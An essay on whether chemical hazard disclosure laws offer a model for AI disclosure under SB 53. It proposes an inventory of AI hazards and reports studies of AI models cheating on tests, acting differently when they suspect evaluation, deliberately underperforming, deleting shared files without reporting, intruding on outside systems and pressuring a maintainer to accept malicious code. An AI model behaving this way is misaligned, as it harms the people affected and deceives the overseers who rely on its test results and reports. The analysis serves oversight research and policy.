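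Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, hope that AI incident reports will similarly lead to enforceable rules. They note that some American agencies can already order recalls of unsafe products, including those that use AI, but lack information about where the risks arise. Officials with a power to refuse also need to know when to use it. The paper also warns that broad or ambiguous reporting duties may produce superficial compliance, so it proposes to begin by requiring reports only of narrowly defined, severe events.

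Disclosure can sometimes reduce a hazard without any new limit. The Center for Progressive Reform says companies often remove a harmful substance from a product rather than disclose it. This would make the product safer for customers who never read a label, but they would not have consented to anything.

Consent therefore requires more than disclosure. Disclosure is still necessary, because a town council that knows nothing about a tank can refuse it but cannot give informed permission for it. The council needs the important facts, and residents need enough of them to judge its decision. They do not need every detail if they can ask for more, as O'Neill's patients can.

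Disclosure is useful for safety, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A ban on storing MIC in bulk would protect families who had never heard of the chemical, while the Tier II form in West, Texas, did not save the firefighters. SB 53 gives Californians some of the information they need to consent. To let them refuse as well, the state would need a public body that could stop a developer from releasing a model or using it internally.

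## Does published hazard information change behaviour?

Knowing about a risk might make people safer even if they cannot refuse it. They could close their windows or buy bottled water, or the company might reduce the hazard to avoid the attention. Economists have looked for both effects since the first TRI figures came out in June 1989. They have better evidence that disclosure changes companies' behaviour than that it informs the neighbours, and some of the best evidence concerns tap water rather than chemical plants.

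### What neighbours learn

House prices offer an indirect test of whether the public noticed the TRI. Buyers who learn that a plant releases a lot of a toxic chemical, and care about it, should pay less for houses nearby. Bui and Mayer, in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, looked for this effect in 247 Massachusetts ZIP codes in the first years of the programme. Houses near factories are often cheap for other reasons, such as poor schools, so they compared changes in prices with changes in reported releases. They measured price changes with an index based on repeat sales of the same houses.

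The study found no detectable effect on house prices. Its estimates were precise enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, that an unusually large fall in releases raised prices by more than 0.5%, or $1,000 on a $200,000 house. The result was the same in places where many people read newspapers. In one version of the analysis, a large fall in releases of carcinogens was associated with a 0.2% rise in prices over four years, but the study made so many comparisons that this could be chance.

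News about the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) was easy to find. Major newspapers ran more than 430 reports on it between 1988 and 1995, and the *Los Angeles Times* printed the names and addresses of leading polluters.

The study's main weakness is that a ZIP code can cover several miles, so an effect on the streets beside a plant could disappear in the average. Bui and Mayer cite a Philadelphia study that used exact locations, but it found that prices closest to the plants had, if anything, risen slightly after the first announcement. Buyers may also have distrusted the figures or assumed that existing rules kept them safe, so the result does not prove they were indifferent to pollution.

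Later disclosures had more effect. In the late 1990s the EPA added heavily polluting industries to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), and their first figures came out in 2000. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland found that house prices near the most toxic of these plants then fell. Buyers seem to respond when the information is new and bad enough.

House prices reflect what buyers know, which may be very different from what long-term tenants know. Asking residents directly would be better, but European authorities seldom check what people living near Seveso sites have understood, according to the Joint Research Centre's workshops.

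There is also little evidence about the American local committees. The EPA surveyed them in 1994, 1999 and 2008 to find out how active they were and whether they followed the law. These surveys probably overstate both, because a committee that has stopped meeting is unlikely to return a questionnaire. The agency's timeline of EPCRA lists no nationwide survey after 2008. The committee responsible for West, Texas, had no plan for the fertiliser depot, but one case is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

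People respond most clearly when a warning comes quickly and they can act on it. In North Carolina, bottled water sales rose by 40% on average when suppliers told households within a day about a less severe violation of drinking-water rules, according to Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise, quick public notification can help prevent millions*. Later notices made no difference to sales. The state did not consistently record how suppliers delivered the notices, so the quick ones may also have been sent in ways that were harder to miss.

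The TRI is much slower. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, noted that the EPA could take up to 18 months to publish the data. The agency has become faster since, but people still cannot use a yearly total to decide whether to close their windows on a given night.

### Why a falling total can mislead

Supporters of the TRI usually point out that reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. The size of the fall depends heavily on the starting year. In Bui and Mayer's national totals, releases fell from 16.3 billion pounds in 1987 to 5.7 billion in 1988, a 65% drop in one year. Industry is very unlikely to have cut its releases that fast, and Bui (2005) writes in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that researchers widely regard the first year's data as unreliable.

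The later falls in chemical releases are more believable, but they still have causes other than cleaner production. Massachusetts lost almost a third of its manufacturing jobs between 1988 and 1992, and releases also fall when factories close.

Changes to the reporting rules also affect the total. The EPA lowered the threshold for lead to 100 pounds in 2001, and Congress added more than 150 PFAS chemicals in 2019. Both changes brought in releases that had been missing. In 2006 the EPA loosened the requirements by letting more facilities file a short form instead of the detailed one, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. Congress reversed this in 2009. Center for Effective Government's *EPA Releases 2006 TRI Data* criticised the EPA for not explaining a 24% fall in reported releases over five years.

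Analysts can deal with some of this by following only the chemicals and industries that were on the list throughout. That doesn't help when companies change what they do in response to a fixed reporting threshold. In a hypothetical example, four plants each use a listed solvent to clean metal, and a plant has to report only if it uses at least 10,000 pounds in a year.

- Plant A uses 12,000 pounds and releases half. Its owner moves some of the work to Plant B, and A's use falls to 9,500 pounds.
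- Plant B goes from 7,000 pounds to 9,500, and also releases half. It never reaches the threshold.
- Plant C releases 14,000 pounds every year. It first reports a cautious estimate of 20,000, then adopts a more accurate method.
- Plant D replaces its listed solvent with an unlisted one that is just as toxic, and releases 4,000 pounds of it.

| Plant | Reported, year 1 | Reported, year 2 | Actual, year 1 | Actual, year 2 |
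|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 4,750 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 3,500 | 4,750 |
| C | 20,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| D | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Total (pounds) | 30,000 | 14,000 | 27,500 | 27,500 |

Reported releases fall by 53%, while the neighbours breathe as much toxic solvent as before. Every plant has obeyed the law.

Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated how much reporting thresholds matter in practice. She used data from Massachusetts, where state law asks plants that stop reporting a chemical to say why but doesn't require them to answer. Up to 40% of the state's decline in reported releases could have come from plants that no longer had to report, though Massachusetts may not be typical. She also found that ranking plants into four groups by releases could put a plant in the wrong group up to 45% of the time, so a resident could easily be misled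 about whether her local factory is among the worst.

Some reports may be wrong. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reported air releases with readings from the EPA's air monitors. Large reported drops did not always match drops in measured pollution. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of real-world numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that some plants were guessing or making figures up.

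These tests are a good reason not to treat the TRI total as a measurement, though neither proves fraud. A monitor may be miles from the plant and also pick up pollution from other sources, and rounding can make honest estimates deviate from Benford's law.

Researchers still depend on Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) data. *Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* (2026) uses TRI reports from 7,447 facilities owned by publicly listed companies. It assumes that releases below the reporting thresholds are small enough to have little effect on its results. That may be true of the overall level of releases, but Bennear's findings make it a risky assumption about trends.

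### Did investors make companies clean up?

Because the totals are hard to interpret, economists have looked for specific ways publication might have put pressure on companies. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied the first release of TRI data, in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures. On the day the data came out, companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value.

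Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day of publication later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. Together, the two studies suggest that publication alarmed investors and that their alarm made companies cut emissions.

Bui found a flaw in the statistics. Studies of this kind usually treat each company's share price as a separate piece of evidence, but the news about all these companies came out on the same day. If something else upset the market for industrial shares that day, hundreds of them would have fallen together.

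Even a slight tendency to move together matters. Suppose there are 400 companies, and σ is the typical size of the daily price changes that general market movements do not explain. If the companies are independent, the standard error of their average change is σ/√400, or 0.05σ. If each pair has a correlation of just 0.05, it becomes

σ × √(1/400 + 399/400 × 0.05) ≈ 0.23σ,

which is more than four times as large. An average loss that had seemed to be three standard errors from zero, and so very unlikely to be chance, would then be only about two-thirds of one.

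When Bui allowed for the shared date, she found no significant effect on the share prices of petroleum companies. Companies that reported to the TRI did about as well as those that did not. This weakens Hamilton's result but does not overturn it, because she re-examined only one industry.

Another possible explanation for Konar and Cohen's finding is that the companies whose shares fell most also had the worst figures, and so the most room to improve. Bui and Mayer found that releases fell most in the places where they had initially been highest, and could not link those reductions to signs of local activism such as education or voter registration.

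Bui explains much of the fall in refineries' toxic releases as a by-product of conventional regulation. She linked the refineries' TRI reports to confidential census data on what they produced and what they spent on pollution control. The refineries really had become cleaner, without switching to unlisted chemicals, but their toxic releases fell as they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants, which the law already limited.

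Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set specific goals for reducing toxic releases. Bui concludes that if the TRI did help, it was most probably because state and local governments used the data to make stricter rules. Nobody had tracked toxic releases before 1987, so she could not tell what the refineries would have done without the TRI.

Cohen, who co-wrote the 1997 study, was confident that the TRI had made companies improve but admitted that nobody fully understood how. He warned that its success might therefore not carry over to other disclosure laws. The warning also applies to AI, because legislators have borrowed the idea of disclosure without knowing which part of it worked.

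### Water suppliers that had to tell their customers

Drinking water provides a better test because the disclosure rules differ by supplier size. Since 1998, American community water suppliers have had to produce a yearly report that includes any violations of federal standards. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only have to provide it on request. Larger ones must publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 customers must mail it, and those with at least 100,000 must also put it online.

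Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Requiring larger suppliers to mail water quality reports to customers reduced their total violations by 30% to 44% and their more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. A weakness of the study is that it covered only one state.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the study with 46,900 suppliers across the country. They matched each supplier above a size threshold with one below it in the same region, with the same type of ownership and water source. They then compared how the two groups changed after 1998.

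At the 500-customer threshold, suppliers that had to publish their reports had averaged 0.127 health violations a year. After 1998 their average fell by 0.023, while that of the matched smaller suppliers rose by about 0.016, a difference of 0.039, or about 31% of the original average. The full statistical model, which also adjusts for size and each state's year-to-year changes, gives a reduction of around 33%. The effect lasted for at least four years. The effects of mailing the report or putting it online were less certain.

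These are the most convincing figures in the American research on disclosure, but they count recorded violations rather than contaminants in the water. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the EPA. Suppliers may also choose when and where to sample to avoid finding a problem, and earlier research found some in Massachusetts doing this. Baker and colleagues could not check 46,900 suppliers for this, but they did test whether suppliers had swapped one violation for another by adding more disinfectant, which kills microbes but can create carcinogens, and found no sign of it.

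It is unclear why the reports worked, but Baker and colleagues think suppliers most likely learned to run their systems better. Customers could not switch, because nearly all suppliers are local monopolies. If angry customers had forced the change, the effect should have varied with their income, education or politics, and it did not.

A company can learn from its own records without publishing them, but confidential reporting may not be enough to make it do so. The suppliers had already been reporting violations to regulators for years when, in 1998, they were required to tell their customers too. The prospect of telling customers may have made managers pay attention, whether or not anybody read the reports.

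Probably few people read the reports. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure laws, found that their scope, quality and use had improved little over the years. A disclosure law can therefore make people safer without informing them, let alone obtaining their consent.

### Newer studies

Recent research has found more cases in which disclosure changed behaviour, along with some unwelcome side effects. Since 2010, American facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions publicly. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* summarises a study by Yang, Muller and Liang that compared power plants above and below the threshold. Plants that had to report cut their emission rates by 7%. But companies that also owned exempt plants shifted emissions to them, and the study found no reduction across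 whole companies.

An AI developer that wanted to avoid attention could do something similar under SB 53 by keeping a risky model for internal use.

Li (2019) used the TRI's size thresholds and its expansion to new industries to show that officials enforcing the Clean Air Act took significantly fewer actions against facilities that disclosed their releases. The officials did not respond to whether the reported figures rose or fell. Perhaps they assumed that publicity would partly substitute for enforcement. If so, a disclosure law could protect the public less than its supporters expect.

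Public access to government files may also change companies' behaviour. Cordis, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom of Information and Corporate Pollution*, found that toxic emissions fell after states passed or strengthened public records laws. They compared pairs of facilities on either side of a state border, which removes many differences in local conditions but not the effect of other environmental laws that the same state passed at about the same time. Still, the result counts against the decision by California, New York and Illinois to exempt AI incident reports from public records laws.

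Journalists can bring information to people who would never request a file. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) studied 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their toxic emissions. Frontier developers get plenty of press attention, but reporters can cover only what they can find out.

*Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest design. It reports a national experiment in 2015 that randomly selected which city governments would face pressure to be more open about pollution. Random selection avoids a problem in most of the other studies, where well-run governments have more reason to be open. Companies in the more open cities broke pollution rules less often, and the air improved. But the experiment made governments, rather than companies,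 more open, and these governments could punish polluters.

The law review article *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* takes the most sceptical view. It uses case studies, including the TRI, to argue that environmental disclosure laws mostly fail to change behaviour, and that the most promising ones work through legal mechanisms rather than persuasion or markets. The water results are hard to reconcile with the claim that these laws mostly fail, but nearly all the successes did involve legal mechanisms. Water suppliers had legal limits to meet, refineries faced pollution rules, and Chinese cities could enforce their pollution rules. SB 53 sets no such limit on how dangerous a model may be.

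### When disclosure works

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure laws on subjects from restaurant hygiene to corporate accounts in their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). They describe a cycle in which people receive information and use it to make different choices, and the company notices and improves to win them back. Disclosure doesn't work if any of these steps fails.

Restaurant hygiene grades are the easiest case of published hazard information changing behaviour. A diner sees a C in the window and eats next door. The owner knows why the customer left and can win them back by cleaning the kitchen.

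Graham has since applied these ideas to AI in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, warning that companies may publish information people cannot use, that busy consumers may have no real choice, and that companies may be unable or unwilling to reduce the risk even if consumers respond. The table sets out the main conditions and how far frontier AI meets them.

| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
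| People get the information when they are making a decision | Partly. Reports come out when a model is released, but the public gets no individual incident reports from the states |
| They can understand it | Experts and some business customers can. Most voters would struggle with a long system card |
| They can act on it | Customers can change products, but this does not protect them from catastrophic risks |
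| The company notices their response | Yes. Developers watch their customers, investors and press coverage closely |
| The company can reduce the hazard | Partly. It can delay a release or add safeguards, but cannot reliably remove every dangerous tendency |
| The information is accurate and comparable | Mostly not. Developers choose their own tests, and California requires no audit |
| Users and officials keep improving the scheme | Possibly. New York can add requirements, but Congress may override the states |

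The third condition is the most serious problem, because most people have no choice about frontier AI comparable to a diner's choice to eat at another restaurant. Pressure has to come from people who can influence the developer, such as large customers, investors, insurers and legislators. This could still work, because a few big customers may matter more to a developer than millions of worried members of the public, but these customers care mainly about risks to themselves. A bank will ask whether an agent might leak its data, and has much less reason to ask about biological weapons.

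A legislature could do more about accuracy. Independent audits like those Illinois will require might catch the equivalent of Plant C's overestimate, or an underestimate, which would be worse. Comparability is harder to achieve because tests of dangerous abilities can differ between developers, whereas a pound of chlorine is the same in every plant.

Graham thinks disclosure laws can take decades to succeed. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 initially left out railroads and banks and did not standardise companies' reports. The laws improved because investors found the information useful, accountants and rating agencies came to depend on it, and repeated crises led Congress to strengthen the rules. AI has some outside evaluators and watchdogs with a similar interest in better disclosure, but far fewer, and there may not be decades to improve AI disclosure.

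### Developers since SB 53

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and there is no good evidence yet that it has made developers behave more safely. The best-known disclosures of 2026, about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, were voluntary, so they are not evidence of the law's effect. The Midas Project's complaints also do not show that any developer changed a decision because of the law.

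SB 53's influence on developers' behaviour will be difficult to measure because the law took effect for every large developer on the same day, leaving no similar exempt group for comparison. Researchers could compare the TRI's effects in different states, but a developer usually offers the same model in all of them. A comparison of 2025 with 2026 would also include the effects of much more capable models, new competitors and the incidents themselves. With only a handful of large developers, one company's change of policy could look like an effect of the law.

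Case studies could still help. Internal records would be direct evidence that disclosure works if they showed that a developer had delayed a model or added a safeguard to avoid publishing an alarming result. The new auditors in Illinois might see such records from 2028. Incident counts would be less useful at first, because a developer that starts looking harder for intrusions will report more of them, just as a plant that installs its first air monitor may discover releases it had never reported.

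## Can AI hazards be listed and measured like chemicals?

A chemical inventory depends on a list of substances, their known properties, a quantity and a place. Every chemical has a registry number, and 624-83-9 means methyl isocyanate in both Bhopal and West Virginia. Reference books give its properties, such as a boiling point of about 39°C. A gauge shows how much is in the tank, and the tank stays in one place. A plant manager can therefore fill in a Tier II form without predicting anything.

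A yearly inventory for AI would need equivalents of the entries in a chemical inventory. Developers can measure the computing power they use and list the systems a model can reach. They are much less able to describe what the model will do in those systems, which is the kind of information neighbours can get about a chemical from its data sheet.

### Names and properties

The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* urges AI policymakers to learn from chemical regulation but acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The set of chemicals to regulate is fairly finite, whereas new AI models keep appearing, and a minor change to a model can make it much more or less safe.

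Different instructions can be enough to change a model's behavior, whereas a new label on a drum of methyl isocyanate would not change its effect on the lungs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking puzzles and audited 1,518 attempts. Models often cheated, for example by searching the internet for the published solution. Telling them not to cheat, and warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's own computers.

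Each entry in an AI inventory would have to identify a version of a model, with its usual instructions and tools, and the developer would have to update the entry when any of these changed.

A list of dangers might be more stable than a list of models. Most developers already plan for the risks of AI being used to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria and found that most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. A form built from these frameworks would cover the dangers companies had already thought of but could miss others.

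### What to weigh

Training compute is the easiest quantity to report. Engineers often estimate it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of pieces of text it learns from. A model with a trillion values and 20 trillion pieces of text needs about

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the threshold in California law. Any later training adds to the total.

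Compute is a poor measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks such gains explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure. It shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and at one quarter it would be 4, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and not to pass each limit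 until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining why loss would make a weak limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives some of the figures for older OpenAI models:

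| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which doesn't always match how capable the model is. GPT-4.5 predicted text best, but o3 was more capable. Developers can also easily game loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

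In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov does not assume, a form that reported only perplexity would miss about half the progress.

Like a model's loss, a chemical's weight does not measure danger, so EPCRA gives each chemical its own threshold. Nobody has a similar way to convert a loss of 0.876 into a level of danger. Each developer also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the loss curves fall but not the loss values. A regulator could partly fix this by testing every model on the same unpublished text.

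Capability tests are closer to what the public wants to know, but they can overstate or understate a model's abilities. In hacking tests by Kouremetis, models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating. The ordinary score therefore made them look much better at hacking than they were. A model might also deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which would make its score too low.

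### Where an internal model is

Who is at risk from a model depends more on what the model can access, such as the internet, customers' data, or the code for training its successor, than on where its weights are stored. A developer can list these permissions and count how many copies of the model are running.

Even a list completed in good faith could be wrong. In the four intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Such a list would probably have described those tests as offline.

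Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking, at this stage, how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures for all three. The oversight measure is the most useful for an inventory because it shows whether a safeguard is working, somewhat like checking that a chemical plant's scrubber is on.

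### Comparing rates of misbehaviour

A data sheet describes how readily a chemical burns or poisons. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is how often it misbehaves in tests.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Results vary widely between models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives figures for the Claude models and the two worst performers.

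| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan writes its own tests and keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. That makes its figures easier to compare than those in system cards, where each company chooses its own tests. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too large to be due to chance, though chance may well explain the gap between Astra and Sol. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an inventory would need a separate entry for each model.

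*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark, whereas the two models are level in the Gray Swan results. Two competent laboratories would not get such different results from weighing the same drum of chlorine.

Researchers also use different denominators. Kouremetis cites two earlier audits of cheating on hacking tests. NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. His own figure is 37.1% of successful attempts. A developer that could choose among these methods would favour the one that gave the lowest rate.

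A regulator could fix the tasks, the definition of cheating and the denominator. It would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly, which would make results harder to compare from year to year. Gray Swan reports on models after their release, so to cover internal models, the law would have to give an outside tester access to them.

Even a perfectly comparable cheating rate would not measure harm. AISI has warned that the same rate could have worse consequences in more capable models, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Better models might cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

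### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, whereas MIC boils at 39°C whether or not it is being inspected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic's narrower measure, the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped something the model chose to do, is 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that an investigator examines the model's internal activity and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Transcripts that score at least 6 are counted. The share for three earlier models was 32% to 36%.

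These figures do not show whether suspecting a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema fairly complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of this effect. Without one, a reader cannot tell how much to adjust the other numbers on the form.

To measure the effect directly, peralice put Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The sentence made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But if it held more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its cheating by a factor of nearly five.

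Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which the model attacked real people during a test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes nothing is real. A developer should therefore not be able to exclude runs in which its model suspected a test.

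Regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers caught the company by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. The equivalent for AI is to examine records of a model's real work as well as its test results, although a model that always treats its input as a possible test may do the same with real work.

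### A sample inventory

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model, Model X, for its own research. The form below combines figures published about different real models, with the model or company in brackets. The version, date and permissions are invented. "Measurable" means the developer could count or look up the answer, "estimated" means the answer depends on the choice of test or method, and "unknown" means nobody has a reliable way to find out.

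| Field | Entry for Model X | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 3, last changed 14 November 2026 | Measurable |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations (the legal threshold) | Measurable |
| Pretraining loss | About 0.876 on the developer's own code (GPT-4.5) | Measurable |
| General capability | 137 on one index (GPT-4.5) | Estimated |
| Effect on the developer's AI research | About twice as fast (Anthropic) | Estimated |
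| Systems it can reach | Company code and test servers; no internet | Measurable |
| Agent actions under review | A percentage for each system, from the developer's logs | Measurable |
| Cheating in tests | 4.1% on one benchmark, about 10% on another (Fable 5.2) | Estimated |
| Chance that one attempt gets past its weapons safeguards | Chemical 1.4%, biological 2.9% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Estimated |
| Suspicion of a test | 96% of cases (Mythos 5.2) | Estimated |
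| Effect of that suspicion | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% in one environment (Fable 5.2) | Unknown in general |
| Intrusions into outside systems | 4 found in about 481 million transcripts (Anthropic) | Estimated, as a minimum |
| Dangerous abilities nobody has tested for | No entry possible | Unknown |
| Chance of a catastrophe | "Low" (Anthropic) | Unknown |

Nearly all the measurable fields on this form describe what the developer does with the model, while those about the model's own behaviour are estimates or unknown. Readers of a Tier II form, which also reports what a company has and where, can look up what the chemical does, but readers of this form would have no such reference for Model X.

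The row on weapons safeguards could mislead readers, because staff may use an internal version of the model with the safeguards switched off. The form should list which version the testers used.

A yearly form would also be too slow on its own. A developer could train a model, use it for six months and replace it before the form was due. EPCRA's 60-day planning notice deals with this problem for chemicals. An AI developer could file a first version of the form when it starts using the model internally, and update it within 30 days of an important change.

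Some of the measurable fields would reveal commercial information. A developer could report compute in ranges, as plants do with chemical amounts on Tier II forms. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures while acknowledging that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

### An incident trigger that includes near misses

A plant must report 10 pounds of chlorine that escapes its site even if nobody is hurt, so the manager does not have to decide whether the leak was serious. State AI laws mostly wait for injury or enormous damage. An AI law could instead define the trigger by what the model did. For example, a developer or outside tester might have 72 hours to notify officials after discovering that a model, in a test or in ordinary use, had:

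- entered, altered or attacked a real system or account without its owner's permission
- disabled, evaded or falsified the monitoring of its own work
- obtained passwords, model weights or computing power that its task did not allow

A single event, even a failed attempt, would meet the threshold. This is strict, but so is EPCRA's default threshold of 1 pound for a newly listed chemical. Officials could later raise the threshold for kinds of events that turned out not to matter.

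An incident at AISI in July 2026 is a good test of this trigger. Testers had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on, which was then normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. This caused no real-world harm, but AISI considers it serious. A law triggered only when someone installed the code would have missed this warning.

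Under the proposed trigger, the developer could cover all nine runs in one report. If an agent read the answers to a puzzle inside a sealed test, the developer would not have to file a separate notice but would count the incident in the inventory's cheating rate. If every such incident required its own notice, a model that cheated in 62.8% of runs would generate too many for officials to handle.

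| | Chemical reportable quantity | Proposed AI trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A set weight within 24 hours | One event of a listed kind |
| Must someone be hurt? | No | No |
| Does it include near misses? | No. A runaway reaction that stays in the tank needs no notice | Yes |
| What the company must judge | How much escaped, and whether it went beyond the site | Whether the model had permission |
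| How the company finds out | Gauges, alarms and smell | Mostly by searching transcripts |

The last row is the weak point because a developer that never searched its transcripts would have nothing to report. The law would therefore have to require developers to search regularly and report how many transcripts they covered. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

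Developers could not identify a model's hazards just by asking it. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on security tasks, and all of them cheated. When researchers asked afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

A public log of near misses is feasible, because a small one already exists. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* sorts cases by how far the agent overreached, whether it deceived anyone, and severity. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is mildly reassuring, but an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to appear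 in the log.

### Would the numbers give false assurance?

Sceptics can argue that Model X's form would be worse than none. A county official who saw 0.8% listed under cheating might conclude that the model was safe for the water company to use, although the figure covers only the scenarios that testers thought to write. Developers would work on improving the numbers reported on the form. And if models behave better in tests as they get better at recognising when they are being tested, the published rates could fall while the danger grew.

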